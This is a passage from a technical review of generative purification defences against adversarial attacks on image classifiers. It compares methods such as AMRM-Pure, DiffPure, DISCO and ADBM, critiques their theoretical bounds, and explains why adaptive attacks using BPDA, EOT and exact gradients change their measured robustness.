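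In one ImageNet example from Dou and colleagues, the hidden patch contains a hole in a roll of tape. With the clean image, the decoder relies mostly on a similar hole and on the surrounding patches. With the attacked image, which looks the same to a person, it gives high weights to distant patches of quite different colour and shape. Dou and colleagues call the difference between the two matrices, A′ − A, the attention matrix variation. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images under AutoAttack, this variation rose steeply at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, and then more slowly towards a ceiling. The reconstruction loss rose with it.

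They also use the change in the patches' descriptions to derive a minimum for the change in attention. The derivation approximates the softmax function and drops the smaller terms, so this minimum is better read as a rough estimate than as a guarantee.

### What the bound proves

The ideal repair would bring the attention matrix back to that of the clean image. A defender can't aim for this directly, because the clean image is unavailable. Dou and colleagues therefore minimise the reconstruction loss, and they justify the substitution with a bound:

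L_rec(attacked) ≥ ½ · L_rec(clean) + (1/2NT) · Σₜ Σᵢ [H · C_A · ‖A′ᵢₜ − Aᵢₜ‖² − c_rec]

Here i runs over N images and t over the decoder's T layers. H and C_A are constants, and c_rec allows for the decoder's imperfect reconstruction of clean images. In words, the loss on attacked images is at least half the loss on clean ones, plus an amount that grows with the average squared change in attention.

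If V stands for that average change, the bound can be rearranged as

V ≤ (2 · L_rec(attacked) − L_rec(clean) + c_rec) / (H · C_A)

So a low loss limits how far the attention can have moved. Suppose the clean loss is 0.10, c_rec is 0.02 and H · C_A is 1. An attacked image with a loss of 0.40 could have a V of up to 0.72. If the repair lowers the loss to the clean value of 0.10, V could still be as high as 0.12.

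Dou and colleagues claim more than the bound shows. They put a two-way arrow between minimising the loss and minimising the change in attention, which suggests that the two problems have the same solution. But the bound gives no upper limit on the loss, so an image could have nearly the right attention and still reconstruct badly. This is possible because the decoder builds its output by applying the attention weights to the encoder's descriptions of the patches, and an attack can distort both. The bound also doesn't imply that the image with the lowest loss is the one whose attention is closest to the original's.

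A more practical reason to doubt the equivalence is that the reconstruction loss is computed without the clean image the attacker started from. A masked autoencoder can't predict fine texture, so slightly smoothing a photograph would probably lower the loss whether or not anyone had attacked it. This fits the results on clean images, where the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy falls from 96.75% to 88.57% after the MAE version of AMRM-Pure processes them.

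The proof of the bound has gaps too. One assumption is that the change in the decoder's overall attention is at most a multiple of the changes in its layers. The last step needs the opposite inequality, but the proof uses "≈" instead. Two earlier steps replace the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which ignores cancellation. For example, (3 − 2)² is 1, but 3² + 2² is 13. The bound is therefore safer to treat as a plausible account of how loss and attention are related.

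The measurements support a weaker claim, that the loss is a reasonable stand-in on average, and the method needs only that. Dou and colleagues repaired 100 attacked images from each of the three collections and found that the loss and the attention change both fell as the repair went on.

### The repair procedure and its two versions

AMRM-Pure starts from the attacked image and repeats the update

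xₛ = Clip(xₛ₋₁ − λ · sign(∇L_rec(xₛ₋₁)), η)

The procedure changes each of a pixel's colour values by a fixed step λ in the direction that would reduce the reconstruction loss, regardless of the size of the gradient. Clipping limits how much the repair can change the image to a threshold η. The published tables of settings leave out η.

A convergence theorem in the appendix assumes that the loss is convex near the clean image, and it covers steps proportional to the gradient, whereas AMRM-Pure takes fixed-size steps. Even if the theorem applied, it would show only that the loss approaches the loss of a clean image.

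The MAE version uses an ordinary masked autoencoder with 4 × 4 patches. On CIFAR-10 it hides a quarter of them and takes 150 steps. The other version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from images with patches missing, so it can both fill gaps and remove noise. This version hides half the patches and takes 25 steps.

To test whether the better generative model alone explained the MaskDiT version's results, Dou and colleagues used the same model for DiffPure-style purification. On CIFAR-10 this gave a robust accuracy of 42.99%, compared with 50.57% for repair by reconstruction loss, so the repair procedure also contributes to the improvement.

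Another trial, meant to show that attention matters, is less convincing. It replaced the masked autoencoder with Context Encoders, an older gap-filling network without attention, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 40.53% to 6.75%, but the two networks differ in more than attention. The same table compares them on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but lists 55.90% for the MAE version, which is the figure that the main results give for the fine-tuned MaskDiT version. The main results give 27.59% for the MAE version, so its lead over Context Encoders, which scored 8.59%, is much smaller than in the table.

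### Fine-tuning brings back the classifier and the attack

So far, AMRM-Pure has needed neither attacked images nor a classifier. Its "robust" variant, RAMRM-Pure, uses both. Following AToP, an earlier method that trains a purifier with a classifier's loss, Dou and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images and use them to attack the whole pipeline. They then adjust the purifier's weights so that the classifier labels the resulting images correctly.

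This requires labelled images, a particular classifier (a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10) and a particular kind of attack. The attacks were within an ℓ∞ budget, but the description of the fine-tuning doesn't name the algorithm that generated them.

The main CIFAR-10 tests use an adaptive attack on the pipeline, with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT runs per step. The classifier is again a WideResNet-28-10.

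| Purifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%), ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy (%), ℓ2 1 | Seconds per batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRM-Pure, MAE | 88.57 | 40.53 | 53.50 | 18.25 |
| RAMRM-Pure, MAE | 90.09 | 45.15 | 60.72 | 11.77 |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 92.03 | 50.57 | 64.53 | 32.85 |
| RAMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 93.11 | 62.13 | 73.57 | 29.73 |

*Results on CIFAR-10 from Dou and colleagues, each an average over five random seeds with 512 test images.*

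The headline result, 62.13%, comes from a purifier trained on attacks against this same classifier. Without such training, the best result is 50.57%, so fine-tuning accounts for more than 11 points, though it adds less than 5 points to the MAE version.

Without fine-tuning, the MAE version is no better than the older DiffPure. With the same larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier, the MAE version scores 42.21% and DiffPure 42.20% at ℓ∞ 8/255. In the ℓ2 test, DiffPure scores higher, at 60.80% against 56.77%.

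Dou and colleagues also report that RAMRM-Pure with MaskDiT scores 75.83% under AutoAttack, while the strongest adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in their comparison scores 63.35%. But the purifier scores only 62.13% under PGD with EOT, so it no longer leads when each system is judged by its lowest reported score.

### Inference cost

Repairing an image takes far longer than classifying it, because each repair step requires a forward and a backward pass through the autoencoder. On an A40 graphics processor, the MAE version takes 18.25 seconds to repair 32 CIFAR-10 images, or about 0.57 seconds each, compared with 12.39 seconds for DiffPure. The MaskDiT version takes about one second per image. On ImageNet, the MAE version takes 31.51 seconds, the MaskDiT version 79.27 and DiffPure 81.54. Among the earlier defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, the slowest took 518 times as long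 as the classifier alone.

The repair time also makes the defence slow to test. An attack with 200 steps and 20 repairs per step requires 4,000 repairs per image. At 0.57 seconds per repair, that takes about 38 minutes per image and more than 13 days for 512 images on one such processor, not including the time to compute gradients through the repair.

### Did the attack follow the whole repair loop?

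Dou and colleagues say that the attack used the exact gradient of the pipeline, computed with methods developed for diffusion purifiers. They do not explain, in the main text or the appendix, how those methods handled the sign function in the update.

A sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so a tiny change to the image normally leaves the sign of each gradient value unchanged. The repair step then subtracts the same correction as before, and the tiny change remains in the output. Apart from the effect of clipping, the exact gradient of the repair over 150 steps is therefore the same as if the purifier had returned its input unaltered. The simplest form of BPDA already assumes this gradient, so the exact and approximate attacks should leave about the same accuracy for this purifier.

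For the MAE version on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Dou and colleagues report 78.89% robust accuracy under BPDA with 20 EOT samples and 40.53% under the exact gradient. The results may differ because the exact-gradient attack used a smooth substitute for the sign function, or because the two attacks differed in some other setting, such as the number of steps. The 40.53% is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is unclear how much further a better attack could lower it.

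Croce and colleagues describe an attack that would be worth trying. Against Shi and colleagues' defence, they averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images that the repair produced. This pushes the whole sequence of images towards a wrong label, and it reduced accuracy under attack to 3.7%. Dou and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

A joint attack very similar to the defence-aware attack on DRAM was also tried, rewarding a low reconstruction loss as well as a wrong label. With 90% of the weight on the wrong label, the unmodified MaskDiT version kept 87.24% accuracy. The full-gradient attack reduced the same purifier to 50.57%. An attack of the type that DRAM withstood can therefore miss much of a purifier's weakness.

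### A relative without masking

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, apply the same idea to a model that removes noise instead of filling gaps. Their purifier adds noise to the image, measures how badly the model reconstructs it, and adjusts the image until the expected error R is small. When the noise level σ is low,

R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ² · ‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² · tr(∇s(x))

where d is the number of pixel values and s is the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more typical images. At a peak of the density, s is zero and the last term is negative, so the error tends to be low there. The repair therefore draws an image towards a more typical one nearby. Something similar may explain why masked repair works, without any equivalence between loss and attention.

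Making an image more typical does not necessarily restore the original, so allowing larger repairs can reduce accuracy on clean images. When Hoang and colleagues raised the maximum ℓ2 distance a repair could move an image from 2 to 3, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 48.17% to 69.08% under a 20-step BPDA attack, but clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 85.68%. The classifier had also trained on purified images, so these results do not show how well the repair works with an unmodified classifier.

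Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their repair loop is hard to differentiate, and their adaptive attacks use only BPDA. With 200 steps, PurSAMERE keeps 67.9% accuracy, which they compare with 42.2% for DiffPure, a figure they label as a BPDA result. Dou and colleagues list the same 42.2% as DiffPure's result under PGD with exact gradients, and report 78.53% for it under BPDA. If Dou and colleagues' labels are right, PurSAMERE appears to do better because it faced a weaker attack than DiffPure did.

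## How do other generative purifiers work, and what does each see in training?

Other generative purifiers range from models trained only on clean photographs to models trained to reduce a particular classifier's errors. PurSAMERE's noise-removing model was trained only on clean images, as were the masked autoencoders in DRAM and the basic version of AMRM-Pure. Training on clean images alone is the usual reason for expecting a purifier's protection to transfer to other attacks and classifiers.

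### Early purifiers trained on clean images

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). This consists of a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training improves each against the other. To purify an image x′, Defense-GAN looks for the z that gives the closest match:

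minimise ‖G(z) − x′‖² over z

It then gives the classifier G(z) instead of x′. Any detail of the image, including the perturbation, can survive only if the generator can draw it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, tested Defense-GAN on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the original settings of 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. Without any attack, accuracy was 92.2% with Defense-GAN and 99.6% with the classifier alone.

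PixelDefend, published the same year by Song and colleagues, stays closer to the incoming image. It uses a PixelCNN, which predicts each colour value from the values before it. It goes through the image value by value and replaces each with the most probable value within a small range of the original. Hoang and colleagues describe this as moving the image towards a local maximum of the data density, which is also the aim of PurSAMERE.

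Nie and colleagues attribute the weakness of early purifiers partly to their generative models. GANs tend to reproduce only some of the variety in their training images, and energy-based models, another early choice, produce low-quality images. Diffusion models do better on both counts.

### DiffPure

DiffPure uses an ordinary diffusion model trained on clean images and leaves its weights unchanged. The noise that the network predicts is the same as the score, apart from sign and scale. The score is the direction in which a noisy image would become more typical.

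Purification has two stages. The first takes the attacked image x′ to a chosen time t* in one operation, multiplying it by √α and adding noise with standard deviation √(1 − α), where α falls as t* grows. The second runs the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one.

Suppose α is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, the usual scale for diffusion models. An attack at 8/255 changes each value by up to 0.063, which the first step shrinks to 0.060. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the size of that change.

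Nie and colleagues support this design with a theorem. As the same noise process is applied to clean and attacked images, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, never increases. With enough noise, the two kinds of image become nearly indistinguishable, so a model that can restore noised clean images should also be able to restore noised attacked ones.

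The theorem doesn't establish how fast the two distributions approach each other, and at the moderate noise level in the example, an attack can remain quite distinct. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a total length of 3.48 on the −1 to 1 scale, of which 3.30 remains after the first step. The noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions, and its standard deviation along the attack's direction is 0.32, so the attack is about ten times as large. A classifier sensitive to that direction could still respond to the attack unless the backward run removes it.

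Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *ADBM*. They argue that attacked images often still differ noticeably from clean ones after noise is added to both, so the backward run starts from images that the model wasn't trained to restore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubt that the shrinking gap explains much of DiffPure's robustness in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They attribute most of it to randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding the most damaging direction.

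### Choosing the amount of noise

Adding too much noise can change what an image shows. The theorem is not specific to attacks, so noise also brings the distributions of, say, cats and dogs closer together. With a large t*, the backward run can produce a convincing picture of the wrong animal. *NADD* calls this "purification error" and illustrates it with data in two clusters, centred at 1 and −1. After enough noise, a point from one cluster can end up in the other.

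Nie and colleagues also give a bound on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x, which holds with high probability:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. The first term on the right is the size of the attack, and the other two measure the possible damage from noise. Those two terms are zero at t* = 0, so the bound is smallest when DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged. The bound accounts for the possible damage from adding noise but not the benefit, so it can't identify the best t*.

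The best noise level, t*, has to be found by experiment. Li, Sun and colleagues use 100 of a diffusion model's usual 1,000 noise steps for CIFAR-10 and 150 for two datasets of larger images. Nie and colleagues describe the best t* as a "sweet spot" that gives high robust accuracy, which a designer can measure only with a particular attack and classifier. A diffusion purifier can therefore be tuned to that attack and classifier even if its network was trained without them.

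*NADD* tries to relax the trade-off by adding much more noise and then correcting the image during the backward run. The correction keeps the result within a ring around the input, far enough to remove the attack but close enough to preserve the object. NADD also uses a faster type of diffusion model. On one H100 graphics processor, it takes 1.08 seconds and 29 steps per ImageNet image, while DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds and 100 steps.

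Changing the sampler, the procedure that runs the diffusion model backwards, can reduce the computation DiffPure needs. On CIFAR-10, Li, Sun and colleagues reduced the backward run from 100 steps to one. Clean accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.80% with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise, and from 90.49% to 17.58% with the original type of sampler.

### Optimising the image under a diffusion model

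Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, use a diffusion model without running it backwards. Their method, ScoreOpt, looks for the clean image x that most probably lies behind the attacked image x′. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | x′) ∝ p(x) · p(x′ | x)

The diffusion model approximates p(x), the probability of the clean image x. The other factor describes how an attacker would change x, which the defender doesn't know, so ScoreOpt has to replace that factor with something else.

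The simplest version leaves it out. ScoreOpt starts from x′ and, at each iteration, picks a random noise level σ, adds noise to the image and removes it in a single pass through the denoiser D. It then adjusts the image to reduce

‖D(x + σ · noise) − x‖²

This loss is small for typical images, whether or not they resemble the input. After many iterations, the image loses its original content, and both clean and robust accuracy drop.

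Zhang and colleagues then tried adding a penalty λ‖x − x′‖² to keep the image near the input. Clean accuracy stayed high but robust accuracy fell sharply, presumably because an image that stays near x′ also keeps much of the perturbation. The version they prefer compares the two images after denoising:

‖D(x + σ · noise₁) − D(x′ + σ · noise₂)‖²

If denoising removes some of the perturbation from x′, this term does not penalize the image for losing that part, but it still penalizes changes to the object. With the term, accuracy levels off as the iterations continue.

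ScoreOpt comes in two forms. One adjusts the image directly, and the other adjusts a noisy copy for only a few iterations, then denoises it. Both use a diffusion model trained on clean images and need no classifier.

PurSAMERE minimises almost the same quantity. Its expected reconstruction error at a given noise level is the simplest ScoreOpt loss divided by σ². Besides limiting how far the image can move, here to a distance r, Hoang and colleagues try to avoid false minima, which errors in the learned score can create. For this they use sharpness-aware minimisation, which judges each image by the worst error R in its neighbourhood:

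minimise, over x with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, the maximum of R(x + e) over ‖e‖ ≤ 1.5

A broad valley in R scores better than a narrow dip, because the error is high close to a narrow dip. At each iteration, the procedure takes a trial step of length 1.5 in the direction that raises the error, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move the image from its position before the trial step. It runs one iteration at each of 232 noise levels, from 50 down to 0.01. With four noise samples per gradient and two gradients per level, one image requires 1,856 forward and backward passes.

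The noise samples come from fixed random seeds, so the same input always gives the same output. Hoang and colleagues fixed the seeds because an attacker who knows them doesn't need to average over random runs, which makes the defence easier to test. They train the classifier with equal weight on original and purified images.

### DISCO and training on pixel error

*DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022), the source of MAEP's purification loss, learns from attacked images. Ho and Vasconcelos argue that a purifier should only need to correct small neighbourhoods of pixels, rather than model whole images as PixelDefend does, because an imperceptible attack leaves the large structures of a picture in place.

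DISCO's purifier has two parts, an encoder and a local implicit function. The encoder turns the image into a grid of features, with 64 numbers for each pixel. The local implicit function is a small network that predicts the clean red, green and blue values at a given position in the image. Its inputs are the features in the 3 × 3 block around the nearest pixel (576 numbers in all), the exact position within that pixel, and the pixel's size. Repeating this prediction at every position produces the purified image, which can be larger or smaller than the input because the function accepts any position.

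The correction may be less local than this suggests. The encoder has 15 blocks with two convolution layers each. If all 30 layers use the usual 3 × 3 filters, a feature can depend on pixels up to 30 positions away, nearly the full width of a CIFAR-10 image. The same range covers only a small part of a high-resolution photograph.

Training minimises a single loss, the ℓ1 distance ‖x − P(x′)‖₁ between the clean image and the purifier's output. This loss compares only colours, but making the training images requires a classifier. Ho and Vasconcelos used 100-step PGD at 8/255 to attack a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-100. They made 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images for each dataset. The purifier therefore learns to undo the errors that one attack produces on one network.

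With 1.6 million parameters, DISCO is small enough to run several times in succession. It is deterministic for a fixed number of runs, but Ho and Vasconcelos also propose choosing that number at random for each image, so that an attacker can't be sure which pipeline to attack.

### Bringing in a classifier's loss or features

A pixel loss treats equal errors in colour as equally bad, although some have far more effect on the classifier than others. Liao and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). It also learns from pairs of clean and attacked images, but its loss compares what they produce inside the classifier. If h(x) stands for the activations at a late layer, HGD minimises

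‖h(P(x′)) − h(x)‖₁

The loss then weights any remaining perturbation by how much it disturbs the classifier. The loss needs no labels, because the clean image provides the target.

Li, Tian and colleagues use the classifier's final answer instead. Their purifier is an auto-encoder with direct connections from encoder to decoder, which preserve fine detail. The weights of the classifier c stay fixed, and training adjusts the purifier P to minimise

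max L(c(P(x + δ)), y) + λ · d(P(x), x)

where the maximum is over perturbations δ within the budget. The left-hand term is adversarial training applied to the purifier. At every update, PGD finds a perturbation that defeats the current pipeline, and the purifier's weights change so that the classifier gives the correct label y. HGD, by contrast, trains on attacks against the classifier alone. The right-hand term compares the purified clean image with the original and discourages unnecessary changes.

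For MNIST, Li and colleagues set λ to 0, which leaves only the classification loss. The purifier can then produce any pattern that the classifier used in training labels correctly, even if it doesn't look like the original digit. Another classifier might mislabel such a pattern. To reduce that risk, they propose training one purifier with several classifiers and adding up the losses.

The neural representation purifier (NRP), which Naseer and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains with features from a separate, pre-trained, classifier-like network rather than from the classifier it protects. The training attack changes an image to move its features in that separate network as far as possible from those of the original. The purifier then learns to restore the features and the pixels, with a discriminator to keep the output realistic. Neither the attack nor the purifier's training requires labels.

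### AToP

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a generative model trained on clean images, then fine-tunes it with a fixed classifier. Before purification, a random transform damages the incoming image to break up the attack. The mildest of its three versions hides a random quarter of the image in small patches. Another adds Gaussian noise before hiding patches. The strongest adds noise and applies four masks that together cover the whole image, so the final picture contains only pixels that the purifier generated.

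For a GAN that fills gaps, the fine-tuning loss, averaged over the training images, is

Q(x′) − Q(P(t(x′))) + ‖x′ − P(t(x′))‖₁ + λ · CE(y, c(P(t(x′))))

Q is the discriminator's score, which is higher for images it rates as real. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and λ is 0.1. The purifier can't affect the first term. The other terms reward realistic images, small changes and correct labels.

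The third term, as printed, compares the output with the attacked image x′, whereas MAEP and DISCO compare it with the clean image. It therefore rewards the purifier for reproducing the attack. This could be a slip, since the text describes staying close to the original examples. But Lin and colleagues also say that the purifier may reconstruct a perturbation as long as the classification remains correct, which fits the printed formula. In that case, only the classifier's loss and the random damage work to remove the attack.

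The training attacks come from FGSM, a one-step relative of PGD. Fine-tuning also improves accuracy on clean images, because it helps the purifier recover information that the classifier needs and the random transform destroys. It raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 84.18% to 90.04% when the transform used noise and masking. With the strongest transform, clean accuracy rose from 75.98% to 80.02%, so the purifier could recover only part of what the transform had removed.

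Lin and colleagues also applied AToP to an autoencoder that combines masking and denoising, apparently DMAE. Using a diffusion model required too much computation, because each training image had to go through the whole purification process before reaching the classifier. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes with the diffusion model, compared with 62 seconds with the GAN.

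### Training diffusion models on attacks

ADBM and ADDT avoid most of this computation. During training, both estimate the clean image from a noisy one in a single pass, so the attack doesn't have to backpropagate through the entire reverse diffusion process. Both keep the classifier fixed.

ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge model, is a response to the objection that DiffPure starts its backward run from unfamiliar images. It trains the model on a path that begins with a noisy attacked image and ends with a clean one. If a is the perturbation and T the step at which the backward run starts, its loss is the average of

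‖bₜ · a + ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε is random noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction, and

bₜ = ᾱ_T · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / ((1 − ᾱ_T) · √ᾱₜ)

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · (ε + bₜ · a)

This is the ordinary diffusion loss, except that ε + bₜ · a replaces the noise in both the network's input and its target. The network learns to remove the attack as part of the noise. The attack also fades out along with the noise during the backward run. With ᾱ_T = 0.9, for example, bₜ falls from 3.0 at the start to about 1.6 when ᾱₜ reaches 0.97, and to 0 at the end.

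ADBM finds a by passing the one-step estimate of the clean image to the classifier and taking three PGD steps at 8/255 to raise the classification loss. It keeps noise and time fixed during each update, so it doesn't need to average over random runs. ADBM then adjusts the purifier's weights to reduce the denoising loss above, so the classifier's loss shapes the attacks but does not directly train the purifier. In this respect ADBM is closer to DISCO than to AToP, except that its attacks also target the purifier and change as the purifier learns.

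Using the classifier to generate training attacks still improves ADBM's robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16, ADBM's robust accuracy averaged 53.5% over adaptive attacks with budgets of ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1 and ℓ1 12. When Li, Sun and colleagues generated the training attacks without the classifier, the average was 50.1%, only one point above DiffPure's 49.1%.

They also prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss. A loss of zero would therefore mean perfect purification, but the loss can't reach zero because noise destroys information and several clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The loss also covers only the kind of perturbation used in training.

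Liu, Liu and colleagues designed adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) to make diffusion purifiers rely less on randomness. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts a perturbation to increase the classifier's error on the diffusion model's one-step estimate, while keeping both models fixed. The second trains the diffusion model on images that contain the perturbation.

Adversarial perturbations don't look like the Gaussian noise that diffusion models are trained to remove. With a limit of 8/255, for instance, many values may be exactly at the limit. ADDT therefore replaces the values in each perturbation with Gaussian random numbers of the same rank, so the largest value becomes the largest random number, and so on. This preserves the order of the values but makes their sizes look like Gaussian noise. ADBM only scales the perturbation by bₜ before adding it.

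The table compares the methods. For speed, it mainly lists computation per image, because published running times come from different processors and image sizes.

| Method | Training images | Classifier information used | Randomness at test time | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | Clean | None | Random starting points | 2,000 gradient steps |
| PixelDefend | Clean | None | None | One prediction per colour value |
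| DiffPure | Clean | None | Noise added in both directions | 100 denoising steps; 4.13 seconds on ImageNet |
| ScoreOpt | Clean | None | Random noise and noise levels | An adjustable number of gradient steps |
| PurSAMERE | Clean | None, but the classifier also trains on purified images | None, with fixed seeds | 1,856 forward and backward passes |
| DISCO | Attacked, with clean targets | Gradients, to make the attacks | None, unless the number of runs varies | One pass per run |
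| HGD | Attacked, with clean targets | Gradients for the attacks, features for the loss | None | One pass |
| Adversarially trained auto-encoder | Attacked and clean | Classification loss, for both attacks and training | None | One pass |
| NRP | Attacked, with clean targets | Features of a separate network | None by default | One pass |
| AToP | Attacked, after pre-training on clean | Classification loss, for both attacks and training | Noise and masks | One pass, or four with the strongest transform |
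| ADBM | Attacked, after pre-training on clean | Classification loss, for the attacks only | Noise added at the start | One to five denoising steps |
| ADDT | Attacked | Classification loss, for the attacks | Noise, depending on the sampler | Same as the diffusion purifier it modifies |

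## How is a purifier's robustness measured, and when does the measurement mislead?

These purifiers vary widely in their randomness and in how much computation they need per image, and both determine how hard a purifier is to test. Its score can also depend heavily on the strength of the attack. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 fell from about 71% in 2022 to about 46% in 2024 because the attacks improved, while the purifier stayed the same.

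### What each attack measures

To attack a whole pipeline, an attacker needs to know how a small change to the incoming image x affects the classifier's loss after purification. By the chain rule, this gradient has two factors:

∇ₓ L(c(P(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image, and J is the purifier's Jacobian, a table of how much each output value changes with each input value. The main tests differ in how they handle J.

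A non-adaptive attack leaves out J and takes the gradient of the classifier alone, at x rather than at P(x). The score measures how well the purifier removes perturbations made by an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

With BPDA, the attacker runs the real purifier forwards and computes g at the purified image, but replaces J with an approximation, usually the identity matrix. This assumes that any change to the input passes through the purifier unaltered. The assumption is reasonable for a purifier that returns nearly the same image, and BPDA works even if the purifier has no usable gradient.

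The approximation can also fail completely. Suppose a purifier replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average, and g is (1, −0.8), so raising the first purified pixel or lowering the second would increase the loss. An attacker using BPDA and PGD's equal-sized steps would raise the first input pixel and lower the second by the same amount, which would leave their average unchanged and achieve nothing. The true gradient with respect to the input is (0.1, 0.1), so the attacker should raise both.

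An exact-gradient attack accounts for J by working backwards through every layer of the purifier. This avoids BPDA's assumption but takes far more memory.

EOT addresses a separate problem, randomness, and an attacker can use it with either kind of gradient. If ξ stands for the random numbers drawn in one run of the purifier, EOT averages the gradient over K runs:

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(c(P(x; ξₖ)), y)

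Averaging 20 independent runs reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

The choice of test can greatly change a purifier's measured robustness. DISCO is a small purifier trained on pairs of attacked and clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Chen and Lu measured its robust accuracy as 85.33% under non-adaptive AutoAttack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, list 47.18% under BPDA and 0.00% under attacks that use direct gradients through the purifier.

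This is a bad sign for MAEP, which also learns from attacked images with a pixel loss and purifies in one deterministic pass. Its score of 88.73% is only about three points above DISCO's non-adaptive score. MAEP might do better than DISCO under an exact-gradient attack, but we can't tell from Chen and Lu's scores, which come from the non-adaptive setting.

### Why early scores were too high

Exact gradients are easy to compute for DISCO but were long impractical for diffusion purifiers. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) names three obstacles: unstable gradients, memory use and randomness.

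A diffusion purifier runs the same deep network many times, so the gradient has to pass back through thousands of layers. Each step scales the gradient, and these changes compound. Over 100 steps, shrinking it by 10% per step would leave only about 0.003% of it, while enlarging it by 10% per step would make it almost 14,000 times larger. In either case, the attacker may get no useful direction.

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every layer, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Many researchers therefore resorted to BPDA. Nie and colleagues instead tested DiffPure with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and doesn't need the stored results. This method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

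Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The resulting gradient is approximate, because the real purifier takes more steps, but it made the attack much stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate process. For GDMP, a version of DiffPure that steers the backward run towards the input image, robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with the surrogate process.

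They also tested SODEF, a test-time defence that doesn't use a diffusion model. Without SODEF, the classifier it protects scores 53.69% under AutoAttack. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used gradients from the adjoint method, but with direct gradients the score was 49.28%, so the defence had lowered robust accuracy. One of the nine defences that Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested in 2022 also appeared to improve robustness but reduced it. When the classifier has some robustness of its own, its score without the purifier is an essential baseline.

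Another way around the memory problem is gradient checkpointing, which stores only the images between denoising steps and recomputes the rest when needed. It gives the full gradient but takes more computation. Kang and colleagues' attack, DiffAttack, uses a version that needs less than a tenth of the memory of an earlier method. To deal with unstable gradients, DiffAttack also tries to push each image in the backward run away from the noisy image at the same step of the forward run. This supplies gradients from the middle of the process, which don't have to travel through the whole chain. They report that DiffAttack lowers robust accuracy by over 20 points more than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by over 10 points more on ImageNet at 4/255.

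Li and colleagues, who proposed ADBM, combined full gradients, computed with checkpointing, with an attack of 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT runs per step. They compared several attacks on DiffPure, using 512 CIFAR-10 test images and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40 |
| Nie and colleagues' original attack, with the adjoint method | 71.29 |
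| An earlier checkpointing attack, with fewer steps or EOT runs | 53.52 |
| Lee and Kim's attack, with the surrogate process | 51.13 |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 EOT runs | 45.83 |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 40 EOT runs | 45.64 |
| Full gradient, 400 steps, 20 EOT runs | 46.16 |

*Results from Li and colleagues. DiffPure's clean accuracy was between 90% and 91% throughout.*

In the last two rows, doubling the number of steps or EOT runs made almost no difference, so the attack had probably levelled off. The remaining 46% is therefore unlikely to be the result of too short an attack, but a different kind of attack might still do better.

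Li and colleagues also found that a long backward run doesn't make DiffPure more robust. With the DDIM sampler, robust accuracy stayed between 41.0% and 42.2% whether the run had 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The extra steps had made DiffPure difficult to test, so tests with weaker attacks had overestimated its robustness.

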